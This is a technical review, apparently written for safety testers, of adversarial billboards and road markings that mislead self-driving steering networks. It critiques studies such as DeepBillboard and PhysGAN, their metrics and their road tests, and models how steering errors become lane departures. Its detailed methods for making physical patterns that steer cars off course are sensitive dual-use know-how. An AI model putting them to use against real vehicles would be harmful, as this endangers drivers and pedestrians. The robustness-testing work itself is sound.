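Here p′ is the pixel's colour and P is the set of printable colours. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. The description and the formula give very different results, as an imaginary printer that can only produce black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1) makes clear:

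| Pixel brightness | Printable | Maximum distance | Product | Distance to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.2 |

Maximum distance gives white a worse score than a light grey that the printer can't produce. Minimising that distance would pull the whole pattern towards mid-grey and remove the contrast the attack needs. The product is zero for every printable colour, as it should be, so the formula is the more reliable version.

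But with a long palette, the product can make the penalty almost vanish even for a colour the printer can't come close to. If a pixel is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, its score is 0.5 to the power of 30, or about one billionth. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which describes printed patches that hide people from detectors, instead uses the distance to the nearest printable colour. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives a squared version of that distance. Either is a better choice than the product for a new billboard test.

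Limiting an attack to printable colours doesn't always weaken it, so a tester can't assume that an attack designed without printer limits is the worst case. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested patches for aerial images by running the same optimisation with a printer's measured colours and with all colours. The printable patch was reliably stronger against three of the six networks that label each pixel by category. The unrestricted patch was reliably stronger against two of the four object detectors, though neither kind had much effect on any detector. The cause of these differences is unknown, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a steering model.

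### Colours as the camera sees them

Lighting also changes how colours appear on camera. To correct for this, the program compares the painted colour of the filmed blank board with its colour in each frame and stores the difference as that frame's adjustment. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a board painted pure yellow, with red, green and blue values of (255, 255, 0), appears on camera as (200, 200, 0). The adjustment is (55, 55, 0), which the program adds when it maps that frame's proposals back onto the board. For the steering model to receive a red value of 180, the printed value has to be 235.

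The method applies one adjustment to all colours in a frame. Zhou and colleagues justify this by observing that the difference was almost the same for all pixels in an image, but they observed this on boards painted almost entirely in one colour. Their own yellow board is evidence against a single adjustment, since red and green each drop by 55 while blue, which starts at zero, doesn't change. The board also can't show how bright blue would change. If the light dims every value to 78% of the original (200 divided by 255), a red value of 100 appears as 78, so adding 55 instead of 22 would overcorrect.

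The white board helps because all three of its channels start at full brightness. Painting a strip of several known colours on the blank board and fitting a curve to how they appear would work better. No correction can make a printed colour look brighter than the light allows, so in the yellow example no printed colour can reach red or green values above 200.

### What tuning changed

The main settings are the starting colour, the batch size, the rule for conflicts, the limit k and the choice of frames. Zhou and colleagues consider eight starting colours, made by switching each of the three colour channels fully on or fully off. Gold, blue and green worked best in their digital and physical experiments. In the one example they plot, yellow did better overall than green.

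Batch size and the conflict rule interact. The two best settings were batches of 5 with the largest-value rule and batches of 10 with the sum. When Zhou and colleagues ran these for 1,000 iterations, they beat the two opposite pairings. They concluded that neither a particular batch size nor a particular rule was clearly better, which is fair. The plots only span average errors from 12 to 16 degrees, and each setting has a single curve. Because the program shuffles frames and accepts some changes at random, a second run with the same settings could give a different result. (With a batch size of 1, step 4 never comes into play, since there is only one frame to consult.)

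DeepBillboard tested k and the choice of frames on a bend in the road from a public dataset by the online school Udacity, where the billboard is visible for 80 frames. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 or so iterations. Optimising on the first 40 frames gave the lowest average error, and optimising on the last 40 gave the highest. Using every second frame or all 80 gave errors in between. Larger values of k, up to 100, usually gave better and faster results. The exception was the first 40 frames, where the billboard is small and changing many pixels made the frames interfere with one another.

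Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend frames with a large billboard and many updated pixels. This advice needs some caution because they don't say whether they measured the error over all 80 frames or only over the frames used for optimisation. If they used only the optimisation frames, the last 40 would score best simply because a pattern has more effect when the board fills more of the image, and the result would be weak evidence of which frames produce the best billboard for a whole drive. A tester can settle this by optimising on each subset and then measuring every pattern on a separate video of the full approach.

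### A sign that still looks normal

DeepBillboard places no limit on how strange the board looks. In *PhysGAN*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2020, Kong, Guo and colleagues tried to produce a sign that would mislead the steering model and still look like an ordinary advertisement. Three of them had also worked on the published version of DeepBillboard.

PhysGAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. One network, the generator, makes a sign. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell it from the original advertisement, and the generator learns to make that harder. A third part, the encoder, consists of the convolutional layers of the steering model under attack. It turns a video clip of the approach into a list of features, from which the generator builds the sign. The generator minimises

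$$L=L_{GAN}+\lambda\,\beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,l_f\big(f(X_{orig}),f(X_{adv})\big)\Big)$$

The first term, L_GAN, gets smaller as the new sign becomes harder to tell from the original. The second term gets smaller as l_f grows, where l_f measures the difference between the steering model's outputs for the original clip, X_orig, and for X_adv, the same clip with the new sign in every frame. λ sets the weight of the attack relative to appearance, and β controls how quickly the exponential falls.

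The exponential is useful because it can't fall below zero. Once the steering error is large, increasing it further barely lowers the loss, so training mainly improves the sign's appearance. With a plain −l_f instead, the generator could always lower the loss by causing a larger error, however odd the sign became. Zhang and colleagues adapted this loss for UniAda, where they apply it to each frame separately. The loss here covers the clip as a whole, so it does nothing to even out the errors between frames.

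Each training round has three updates. The discriminator learns to distinguish the current sign from the original while the generator stays fixed. The generator then learns to fool the discriminator. Finally, the program maps the current sign onto the sign's four corner positions in every frame, runs the steering model, and updates the generator to increase the steering error. The steering model's weights never change, but the method needs access to them, so this is also a white-box attack.

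PhysGAN uses gradients to update the generator's weights, whereas DeepBillboard uses them to edit individual pixels and needs rules for conflicts between frames. PhysGAN's calculation combines the gradients from all frames automatically. Kong and colleagues increased the sign's contrast before printing to help it withstand changes in light, instead of measuring a colour adjustment.

DeepBillboard attacked three steering models: DAVE-2 and two entries from a Udacity competition, Cg23 and Rambo. The researchers first rebuilt each model to take clips of 20 frames instead of single images, so the DAVE-2 in these tests differs from NVIDIA's. For the physical test, they also trained DAVE-2 on videos of driving the same approach, past the same sign, that they later used for the attack. A model trained on so little footage of other roads may be unusually easy to mislead.

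Their comparisons used advertisements for the Apple Watch and McDonald's. In the digital tests, on the same seven scenes as DeepBillboard, the largest error per scene for DAVE-2 was between 11.6 and 17.7 degrees. The fast gradient sign method, applied to the sign alone and computed from the middle frame, reached only 2.9 to 8.0 degrees. When allowed to alter the whole image, it reached 14.5 to 21.2 degrees, but no one could carry out that attack on a road.

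For the physical tests, Kong and colleagues printed the signs and filmed the last 70 feet of the approach at 20 mph. They compared PhysGAN with two controls and with the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which they adapted to steering. The table gives the largest steering-angle error in degrees.

| Sign | DAVE-2 | Cg23 | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysGAN | 13.6 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| Adapted sticker method | 6.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
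| Random noise | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Original advertisement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

PhysGAN's lead is large, but the sticker method was at a disadvantage because it optimised its pattern for a single scene. The control figures also contain mistakes. For random noise on DAVE-2, the reported mean squared error is 2.48, but it cannot exceed about 1.04 if the largest error is 1.02, as reported. The gap between PhysGAN and the controls is too wide for these mistakes to change the ranking.

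The per-frame results from Kong and colleagues' physical tests of PhysGAN show a steering error of 19.17 degrees in one frame, the last of 20 with the McDonald's sign. Their introduction wrongly claims that PhysGAN misleads the average steering angle by up to that amount. Averaged over all 20 frames, the error was 4.8 degrees for the McDonald's sign and 7.2 degrees for the Apple sign. Over the first nine frames with the McDonald's sign, it averaged only 0.8 degrees, so the pattern barely worked for almost half of the approach.

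Kong and colleagues also tried to find out where the errors would take a car. A driver steered by hand according to the calculated error, driving at 5 mph for one second per frame. With the PhysGAN sign, the car reached the kerb after 10 seconds, 1.5 metres off its path. It strayed 1.09 metres with the sticker method, 0.47 with the original sign and 0.29 with random noise, and did not reach the kerb in any of these three tests. The method exaggerates the danger because each error acted over about seven times as much road as it would in normal driving. A car travels 2.2 metres in one second at 5 mph, but a car at 20 mph that steers 30 times a second travels only 0.3 metres between commands.

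It is also unclear how well the disguise works. Kong and colleagues call their signs visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they support this only with example pictures, not with a test on human observers. Zhang and colleagues disagree, listing both PhysGAN and DeepBillboard among the attacks that people can easily detect. Kong and colleagues didn't run DeepBillboard on their rebuilt models, so there is no measure of how much steering error an attacker gives up to make the board look normal.

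## Driving past the billboard and reading the results

Zhou and colleagues tested their billboards on a computer by pasting patterns into recorded driving scenes and running four steering models on the altered frames. They also drove past printed patterns on a campus road with a dashcam running and later fed the video to one of the models. Both tests were open-loop, meaning the model's output never controlled the car.

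### Two numbers for a drive-by

M0 is the average steering-angle error over a drive-by. M1 is the share of frames in which the error exceeds a threshold τ. For n frames,

$$M_0=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i')-f(x_i)\big),\qquad M_1=\frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i')-f(x_i)>\tau\,\}}{n}$$

Here f is the steering model, x_i is frame i without the pattern and x_i′ is the same frame with it. Zhou and colleagues define both measures over every frame that any passing car could capture, but calculate them from a few recorded videos.

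M0 averages the signed errors, with left positive, so errors of 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right cancel out. That suits an attack that always pushes the same way, but it can make a control look steadier than it was. When Kong and colleagues drove past an ordinary Apple Watch advertisement, the errors averaged 0.3 degrees with signs and 0.7 degrees without.

The sign of the steering error causes a bigger problem in M1. Errors to the right are negative and cannot exceed a positive threshold, so the printed formula gives zero for any board that steers the car right. Zhou and colleagues report values above zero for such boards, so they must have reversed the sign. Anyone reusing M1 should multiply each error by +1 or −1 for the intended direction before comparing it with τ.

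For the road test, τ was 19.8 degrees, the estimated error needed to reach the one-metre threshold in ten frames at 20 mph. But M1 doesn't measure whether the bad frames are consecutive. Thirty bad frames out of a hundred score 30% whether they are consecutive or scattered, although the car can correct scattered errors much more easily. The longest unbroken run of bad frames is therefore worth reporting too.

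M0 also depends on where the recording starts, because errors are usually small in the early frames, when the board looks small. The PhysGAN sign with the McDonald's advertisement averaged 4.8 degrees over 20 frames, but 8.3 degrees over the last ten, so M0 values are only comparable between tests that start at the same distance. M1 can miss smaller errors. Neither of the two PhysGAN signs with published per-frame results caused an error above 19.8 degrees in any frame, so both would score zero.

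### Seven recorded scenes

The digital test used seven scenes of straight and curved roads, each 20 to 80 frames long, from three public collections of driving video. Three of the four models are versions of DAVE-2, and the fourth, Epoch, comes from the Udacity competition.

| Model | How it differs | Average error per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Dave_V1 | The original DAVE-2 design | Above 10° in six of the seven scenes |
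| Dave_V2 | Different starting weights; no initial normalisation layer | Above 16.7° in every scene |
| Dave_V3 | Three fewer layers; dropout; training images cropped to the road | 0.44° to 25.01° |
| Epoch | Separate design with dropout; no such cropping | Smaller than for Dave_V1 and Dave_V2, larger than for Dave_V3 |

The highest average for any model and scene was 41.93 degrees.

Dave_V1's average error was below 10 degrees in only one scene, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the small size of the billboard there. Their measurements don't support this explanation. The billboard filled between 0.7% and 3.1% of the image in that scene. In three other scenes it filled at most 0.8%, 1.7% and 2.1%, yet the average error was above 10 degrees in all three. The billboard's position or surroundings may have mattered more than its size. Dave_V1's error grew as the billboard got bigger in four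 of the seven scenes, but in one of the curved-road scenes it was largest in the middle of the approach.

They give two reasons for Dave_V3's smaller errors. One is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, which they say also deactivates parts of the pattern. This explanation is doubtful, because software normally turns dropout off after training. Dropout could still have helped indirectly, by making the trained network rely less on any one feature.

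The other reason, cropping the training images to the road, fits the results better. Epoch also has dropout but no cropping, and its errors were larger. But the two networks also have different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping. Dave_V3 barely reacted to a billboard in one scene but was 25 degrees off in another, so a test at a single site could easily miss the problem.

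Dave_V2's large errors are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as underfitted, meaning it hadn't learned its training data well. Such a model might react strongly to any change on the board, and they did not report results for a random pattern for comparison. Kong and colleagues did include random noise in their digital tests of other models. It never caused an error above 5.8 degrees, while the largest error with a PhysGAN sign was at least 10.4 degrees in every scene. Their figures for the original advertisement are less reliable, because in five of the seven scenes they are identical for DAVE-2 and Cg23, which looks like a copying mistake.

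### The test on the road

The printed board measured 6 by 4 feet and stood beside a straight campus lane. A person drove an ordinary car towards it with a dashcam behind the windshield. Filming began about 100 feet away and stopped when the car passed the board. The car passed it at 20 mph, twice the car's speed in the training videos.

Zhou and colleagues repeated this in sunny, cloudy and dusk conditions, each time with one pattern designed to steer the car left and one to steer it right. The model was Dave_V1. In the table below, the expected error is M0 with the finished pattern pasted into the training videos, and the measured error is M0 in the test video of the printed board. The ratio in the fifth column is calculated from their figures.

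| Light | Intended direction | Expected error | Measured error | Measured ÷ expected | M1 (frames above 19.8°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 0.38 | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | −20.09° | −15.49° | 0.77 | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 0.63 | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | −26.54° | −8.45° | 0.32 | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0.50 | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | −20.40° | −11.37° | 0.56 | 26% |

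All six boards moved the average in the intended direction. If each direction were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

Altogether, 268 of 900 frames (30%) exceeded the threshold. If the six cases contributed equal numbers of frames, the left-steering board at dusk accounts for more than half of those 268, and about 16% of the frames in the other five cases exceeded the threshold.

The total of 900 frames is puzzling, because six passes over 100 feet at 20 mph would produce only about 610 at 30 frames per second. Either some cases include more than one pass, or the speed, distance or frame rate differed from the description. The results table has one figure per case and doesn't show how much results varied between repeated passes. Frames from the same pass are also very similar, so the 900 frames amount to far fewer than 900 independent tests.

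The two sunny cases show why a tester needs both measures. The right-steering board had the larger average error, but the left-steering board had more frames above the threshold. Those frames contribute at least 6.3 degrees to the left-steering board's average of 8.88, so the remaining two-thirds of its frames averaged less than 4 degrees. The left-steering board did little for most of the approach and then caused large errors. The right-steering board's effect was more consistent. Even if every frame above the threshold had reached 40 degrees, the edge of the published plot, its other frames would still have averaged nearly 10.

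A board with an M1 of zero can still be dangerous. The left-steering board on the cloudy day never caused a steering error above 19.8 degrees, but by the same estimate, an error of 4.86 degrees lasting the full 100 feet would take an uncorrected car about 2.6 metres off its path.

### How much of the effect survived

On average, the printed boards caused about half the expected error. Zhou and colleagues write that the measured error was in many cases "only slightly smaller" than expected, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The best board caused an error 23% smaller than expected, and the other five caused errors 37% to 68% smaller.

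The digital results also didn't reliably predict which pattern would work best on the road. In sunny conditions, the left-steering pattern had the higher expected error but the lower measured error. At dusk, the right-steering pattern had the second-highest expected error of all six and the second-lowest measured error. A tester who generates several patterns should therefore print more than the one with the best digital score.

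Some of the loss comes from new views of the board, because the expected error was calculated on the same videos that the program used to optimise the pattern. That error is probably higher than the pattern would achieve on a new video of the same road. To separate this from the loss caused by printing, lighting and the camera, the tester films the blank board again at 20 mph, pastes the pattern into that video and calculates M0. Suppose the result is 20 degrees on the training videos, 16 on the new video and 11 with the printed board. Then 4 degrees of the loss come from the new views and 5 from the other causes.

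### Comparing two different drives

In the digital tests, each altered frame can be compared with one that is identical except for the pattern. This isn't possible on the road, because the camera can't film the same moment with and without the printed board. The reference has to come from another pass, presumably the one past the blank white board, so any difference between the passes in the car's position, the daylight or the camera's exposure becomes part of the measured error.

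This could matter a great deal at dusk, when the light changes within minutes. The left-steering board exceeded the threshold in every dusk frame, even those from 100 feet away, where a 6-by-4-foot board fills only about 0.3% of a widescreen image with a 60-degree field of view. In sunny conditions, the errors grew as the car approached. An error already above 19.8 degrees at the start suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the reference was off by a constant amount.

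Comparing the left- and right-steering boards directly removes any offset they share. The gap between their measured averages was 24.4 degrees when sunny, 16.2 when cloudy and 34.9 at dusk. If the two boards were equally strong at dusk, each would account for about 17 degrees, instead of 26 for one and 8 for the other. These gaps are the best evidence in the road test because the boards were the same size and stood in the same place. Unless conditions changed sharply between passes, what was printed on the boards had a large effect on Dave_V1.

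The reference steering angle is also the model's own output rather than the correct angle. This hardly matters here because the lane was straight and Dave_V1 steered almost straight past the white board, as a careful driver would.

### Bright boards and dark boards

The sunny left-steering board was bright and the right-steering one was dark, so Dave_V1 may have been reacting partly to the board's brightness and not to the details of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, but it is plausible because a pattern's average colour remains visible from farther away than its fine detail. An optimiser that has to affect distant frames could easily end up making the whole board lighter or darker.

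The white board provides some evidence that brightness alone doesn't explain the steering error caused by the left-steering pattern. White is at least as bright as anything a printer can put on the board, yet the model steered almost straight past it. The pattern's colour might still explain the error. The road test had no plain dark board, so there is no equivalent evidence for the right-steering pattern.

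If a plain dark board made the car steer to the right, that would be a serious but ordinary fault that any dark advertisement could trigger.

### Controls for a drive-by test

Comparison with a blank board shows that the model reacts to something printed on the adversarial board. To find out what, the tester needs boards that share some of the adversarial board's properties but not others. The billboard specification above includes two of these, an ordinary advertisement and a random pattern. The advertisement should match the adversarial board in average brightness and contrast. Three more controls would also help.

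| Control | What it shares with the adversarial board | What a large error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Blank board, filmed again on separate passes | Size and position | Passes differ too much for small errors to mean anything |
| Plain board in the pattern's average colour | Average brightness and colour | The model reacts to a light, dark or coloured area |
| Ordinary advertisement, matched as above | Average brightness and contrast | The model reacts to any busy image beside the road |
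| Adversarial board hung upside down | Every colour, the contrast and the print quality | The exact arrangement of the pattern matters little |

The upside-down board is the cheapest of these because it needs no new print. Its average colour from far away would also stay the same, so it is a good check on the brightness explanation.

The error due to the pattern is the adversarial board's error minus the closest control's. If a plain dark board caused an error of 10 degrees to the right in sunny conditions, the pattern would account for only about 5.5 of the right-steering board's 15.5 degrees.

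Kong and colleagues filmed two controls, the original advertisement and random noise, which are both better controls than a blank board. In their published per-frame results, the original advertisements never caused an error above 2.2 degrees. But the model's training videos showed the original sign, so a small error is expected, and a different advertisement might have caused a larger one. The noisy sign doesn't rule this out if it still resembled the original.

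Repeated passes are just as important as the choice of boards. If M0 varies between passes of the same board with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, a 5-degree difference between two boards could easily be chance with only one pass of each. With 20 passes of each, the tester would know the difference to within about 1.9 degrees at 95% confidence. The order of the passes should also be random. If all the blank passes come first, a change in the light will look like an effect of the adversarial pattern.

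### A driver who stays on course

Zhou and colleagues tested the printed boards only on Dave_V1, the model whose weights they had used to make the boards, so the results don't show whether an attacker without access to the model could succeed. They could have run their three other models on the same road videos to see whether the attack transferred. One advantage of an open-loop test is that a single recording can be used to test any number of models, including ones that don't exist yet.

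The main disadvantage is that a human driver kept the car on course whatever the model's output was. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real test needs an autonomous car, which they didn't have. To compensate, they filmed extra drives in which the car moved abnormally and used these videos when generating the patterns. The videos add more views of the pattern, but they can't show which of those views a misled car would reach.

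von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, explain why this matters. A car limits how quickly its steering can change, so it may never carry out a large error that lasts for only one frame. A pattern optimised on many recorded frames can cause a longer deviation, but it then undermines itself. The further it pushes the car from the recorded path, the less the camera's view resembles the frames that shaped the pattern. In one of their simulated examples, patterns from earlier techniques made the car swerve, but it recovered.

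DeepManeuver avoids this by generating the billboard while a simulated car drives past it. After each step, the program adds the car's new view to its collection and updates the pattern. The update has to push the steering towards the attacker's target in the newest view while preserving the steering that brought the car there. Von Stein and colleagues report that this forced the intended manoeuvre 20.7 percentage points more often on average than earlier techniques, including DeepBillboard. They ran the comparison entirely in simulation, so it tested the effect of updating the billboard during the drive, but not how well either kind of board would survive printing.

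## From wrong steering commands to a wrong path

A steering command changes a car's heading, and the new heading then carries the car sideways. A brief error therefore moves the car very little, and later commands may undo it. To judge whether the errors from a drive-by would take a car out of its lane, a tester has to convert the steering angles into a path and then find out how the driving model reacts once the car has left its usual line.

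### What the one-metre estimate assumes

Zhou and colleagues calculated their threshold, 19.8 degrees for 0.33 seconds, with the formula v·t·sin(Δθ). Here Δθ is an error in the steering angle, which only determines how quickly the car's heading changes. The formula would be right for an error in the heading itself, because it describes a car that travels in a straight line at 19.8 degrees to the lane from the first instant.

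Tyre grip limits how far a steering error can move a car, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the car's details. Ordinary tyres on a dry road can accelerate a car sideways at about 9.8 m/s² (1 g) at best. At that rate, a car that was going straight moves ½ × 9.8 × 0.33² = 0.53 metres sideways in 0.33 seconds, so no steering error could move it a metre in that time.

### The same errors on a curved path

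The bicycle model is the simplest standard description of how a car turns. It replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel in the middle and assumes that the tyres don't slip. With L for the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles), v for the speed and δ for the angle of the front wheels,

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt}=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=v\sin\psi$$

Here ψ is the car's heading relative to the lane and y is its sideways position. At a constant δ the car follows a circle of radius L/tan δ. After s metres it is roughly s²·tan δ/(2L) to the side of its original line, as long as it hasn't turned far.

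To use the model, a tester has to know whether the network outputs the angle of the steering wheel or of the road wheels. Zhou and colleagues say the Udacity data records the steering wheel's angle, but they give no unit for the output of Dave_V1, the network in their road test. The road wheels turn much less than the steering wheel. At a steering ratio of 15:1, turning the steering wheel 19.8 degrees turns them 1.32 degrees.

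The figures below come from a bicycle-model calculation, not from Zhou and colleagues' results. They assume a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the 15:1 steering ratio, a steady 20 mph, a steering error that starts at its full size, and no correction by the steering model or a driver. The last column applies an error of 8.88 degrees, the average for the left-steering billboard in sunny conditions, for the 3.4 seconds the car takes to cover the whole 100-foot approach.

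| Calculation | 19.8° for 0.33 s | 8.88° for 3.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Sine formula | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Bicycle model, angle of the road wheels | 0.57 m | The car turns through more than a right angle |
| Bicycle model, angle of the steering wheel | 0.04 m | 1.8 m |

Even 0.57 metres is slightly too high, because it would require a sideways acceleration of 10.7 m/s², at which most cars would slide. If the output is a steering-wheel angle, the error that defines the threshold moves the car 4 centimetres, and the 4.86-degree error from the cloudy day moves it about 1.0 metre over the full approach, compared with 2.6 metres by the sine formula.

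A tester can identify the unit by running the model on a bend of known radius. A 100-metre radius requires about 1.5 degrees at the road wheels and 23 at the steering wheel, so the two are hard to confuse. NVIDIA's original DAVE-2 avoided the problem by using 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because that value describes the same curve in any car.

### Duration, timing and speed

For small angles, the distance off line grows in proportion to the angle and to the square of the time. In the bottom row of the table, the longer error is less than half the size of the brief one, yet it moves the car almost 50 times as far. Duration therefore matters more than peak error, so a list of the frames with the largest errors is a poor guide to danger.

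A car can also leave many lanes by moving less than one metre sideways. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a study of lane-centring software, puts the distance needed at 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road, based on typical US vehicle and lane widths. The next table shows how long a steady steering-wheel error would take to move the car that far, under the same assumptions as before.

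| Steering-wheel error | 0.285 m | 0.735 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.8 s | 2.9 s | 3.4 s |
| 10° | 1.3 s | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| 20° | 0.9 s | 1.5 s | 1.7 s |

Doubling the error shortens these times by only about 30%.

The timing of the largest errors also matters. Suppose the error is 3.74 degrees for the first 68% of the approach and 19.8 degrees for the rest, which is roughly what the sunny left-steering board caused. The average is still 8.88 degrees, but the car ends up 1.1 metres off its line instead of 1.8. If the large errors came first, it would end up 2.5 metres off, because it would travel most of the approach with the wrong heading. Billboards tend to have their largest effect at the end, which limits how far they can move the car before it passes them.

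A car with a steady steering error follows the same arc at 40 mph as at 20 mph, so it is just as far off course after 100 feet. At 40 mph it covers that distance in 1.7 seconds instead of 3.4, which leaves the driver half as long to react.

Testers can put the error from each frame of a recorded open-loop drive into the two equations above and plot the path of an uncorrected car. This is an easy way to choose which boards to take to a test track. The equations can also estimate where the car would have gone if a safety driver ends a track run early. If the car was 0.4 metres off line and heading 3 degrees away from the lane when the driver took over, it would have passed the one-metre mark about 1.3 seconds later even with the wheels straight.

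### How feedback changes the result

A path calculated without the model's corrections is only a first estimate, because every wrong command changes the camera's next images. When the car drifts left, the lane appears further to the right in the image, and a model that has learned to recover will steer back. Its output is then the sum of the steering error the pattern causes and the model's own correction.

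In an invented example, a billboard on the left adds a constant 9 degrees of left steering, and the model steers back by 15 degrees for every metre the car is left of centre. The car drifts left until the two cancel, 0.6 metres from the centre, and stays there while the billboard is in view. But the billboard may look bigger, or move towards the middle of the image, as the car turns towards it. If this adds another 6 degrees of left steering for every metre the car drifts, the car settles 1 metre from the centre. If it adds 15 degrees per metre or more, the correction never cancels the billboard's effect and the car keeps drifting left.

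Feedback can also weaken the pattern's effect. If the board stands on the right and pushes the car left, it moves towards the edge of the image as the car turns away. A model can reliably correct only errors like those in its training data, so one that learned to recover from half a metre off-centre may behave unpredictably at two metres. Open-loop recordings don't show these effects, so the tester has to let the model drive.

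### Painted lines in a simulator

Early closed-loop experiments used CARLA and the small driving networks that came with it. Those networks are now old, so their crash rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments exposed measurement problems that still matter.

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on simulated roads and let two models drive over them. One model learned by imitating human drivers and the other by trial and error. Most of the work focused on the imitation model, which drove better. The attack needed no access to the network's gradients. A program chose the position and angle of the lines, ran a drive of 20 to 40 seconds, scored the result and tried again.

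Trying every combination for two independently placed lines would have taken 12,960 drives per scenario. Boloor and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the pattern and uses it to choose the next pattern to test. Each search tested 400 random patterns, then 600 chosen using the model.

The table compares three scores for guiding the search. It gives the share of the 600 chosen runs in which the car entered the opposite lane.

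| Score | Straight road | Left bend | Right bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the steering angles | 1.0% | 81.8% | 24.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 76.2% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| Sum of absolute steering differences from a normal drive | 77.3% | 99.8% | 100% |

These percentages measure how productive the search was. The optimiser keeps trying patterns similar to those that have already worked, so 100% is not the probability that a given painted line would cause a crash. On the right bend, 95.2% of the runs with the best score also ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road and none on the left bend.

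The sum of steering angles did so badly on the straight road because the model steered back after a successful pattern made the car swerve, and the opposite angles cancelled. The model could steer back because its training had included cars placed at random positions off the normal line. DeepBillboard's M0 also averages signed errors, so in a closed-loop test it could be close to zero for a car that had crossed into oncoming traffic. On the left bend, a successful pattern also made the car speed up, which no steering measure would show. A closed-loop test should therefore record position and speed as well as steering angle.

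Boloor and colleagues also looked at why the lines worked. Adding the lines on one right bend changed the model's steering output from +0.58 (right) to −0.18 (left). They traced the strongest activations back to the image and found that they resembled those on a left bend, where the model was following a kerb. They suspect that the model responded to the lines as it would to a kerb. If so, skid marks or leftover construction markings could cause the same failure without an attacker.

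They then tried to make the car take a different route through a three-way junction without hitting anything or breaking a rule. The success rate was highest, at 25.9%, for making the car go straight when it should have turned right. No pattern made the car turn left when it should have gone straight.

### Preparing a pattern for the car's corrections

Running a thousand simulated drives per pattern is slow, and impractical with a real car. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that pastes coloured rectangles into recorded frames, as DeepBillboard does with its pattern, and adjusts their shape and colour using gradients. The program needs only 61 simulator runs per scenario, nearly all of them for calibration. The whole process took up to 2.5 hours, compared with 7 to 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation.

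The calibration solves a problem that DeepBillboard left unsolved. In each of 22 runs, the simulator painted the whole patch of road a different colour. The program used these runs to calculate how each mixture of red, green and blue appears on camera, instead of applying one fixed adjustment to every colour.

To deal with corrections, Yang and colleagues recorded three drives of each scenario, one following the model's own commands, one with random deviations to the left, and one with random deviations to the right. The program made a right-pushing pattern from the normal and right-hand drives, since they include what a car already drifting right would see. It made a left-pushing pattern from the normal and left-hand drives, then kept the more effective of the two patterns.

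They tested the results by letting CARLA's imitation model drive ten times in each of 40 scenarios, among random traffic and pedestrians. They scored the driving with the penalty system of a CARLA driving competition, which gives 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. The table shows the average penalty by number of rectangles.

| How the program made the pattern | 3 rectangles | 4 rectangles | 5 rectangles |
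|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, normal drive only | 3.79 | 5.04 | 4.17 |
| Gradients, three drives pooled | 5.28 | 5.39 | 6.54 |
| Gradients, drives paired by direction | 6.04 | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 4.53 | 3.79 | 4.73 |

Adding the off-line drives clearly helped. With five rectangles, pairing the drives by direction raised the penalty by 59% compared with using only the normal drive, but increased the average distance from the normal path by just 8%. A small extra deviation can make a car hit something, so it makes sense to report both measures. Using five or seven drives brought no consistent improvement over three. The case for pairing over pooling is weaker because the advantage is small with five rectangles, but pairing scored higher for every number of rectangles tested.

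A tester could easily apply this to DeepBillboard's three training videos by making the left-steering board from only the central and left-hand videos, and the right-steering board from only the central and right-hand ones.

The patterns were made for clear weather at noon, and the average penalty with five rectangles fell from 6.65 in those conditions to 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. Straight roads were again the hardest to attack, with an average penalty of 4.86, compared with 9.04 for right turns. DeepBillboard's road test took place on a straight lane, where a model has the best chance of recovering.

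### A billboard that reacts to the car

A digital billboard can change its image as the car moves, while a printed one has to work from every position the car might reach. In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (2019), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues attached a camera to a billboard in CARLA to estimate the approaching car's position and heading. The attacker chose a path in advance, calculated the steering angle needed at each point along it, and displayed an image that would make the driving model output that angle.

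The images come from a loop. The program makes one for the car's starting position, simulates the car's response, makes another for the new position, and repeats until the positions and images stop changing. Each image minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\big|N\big(T(f_p(C,M))\big)-s_{des}\big|+R(M)$$

M is the image on the billboard, and f_p pastes it into the camera frame C as seen from position p. T is a random change in light, blur or position, N is the driving model, and s_des is the steering the attacker wants. R(M) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The attack uses expectation over transformation with a target steering angle for each position. DeepBillboard only maximises the steering error, so it can't control where the car ends up.

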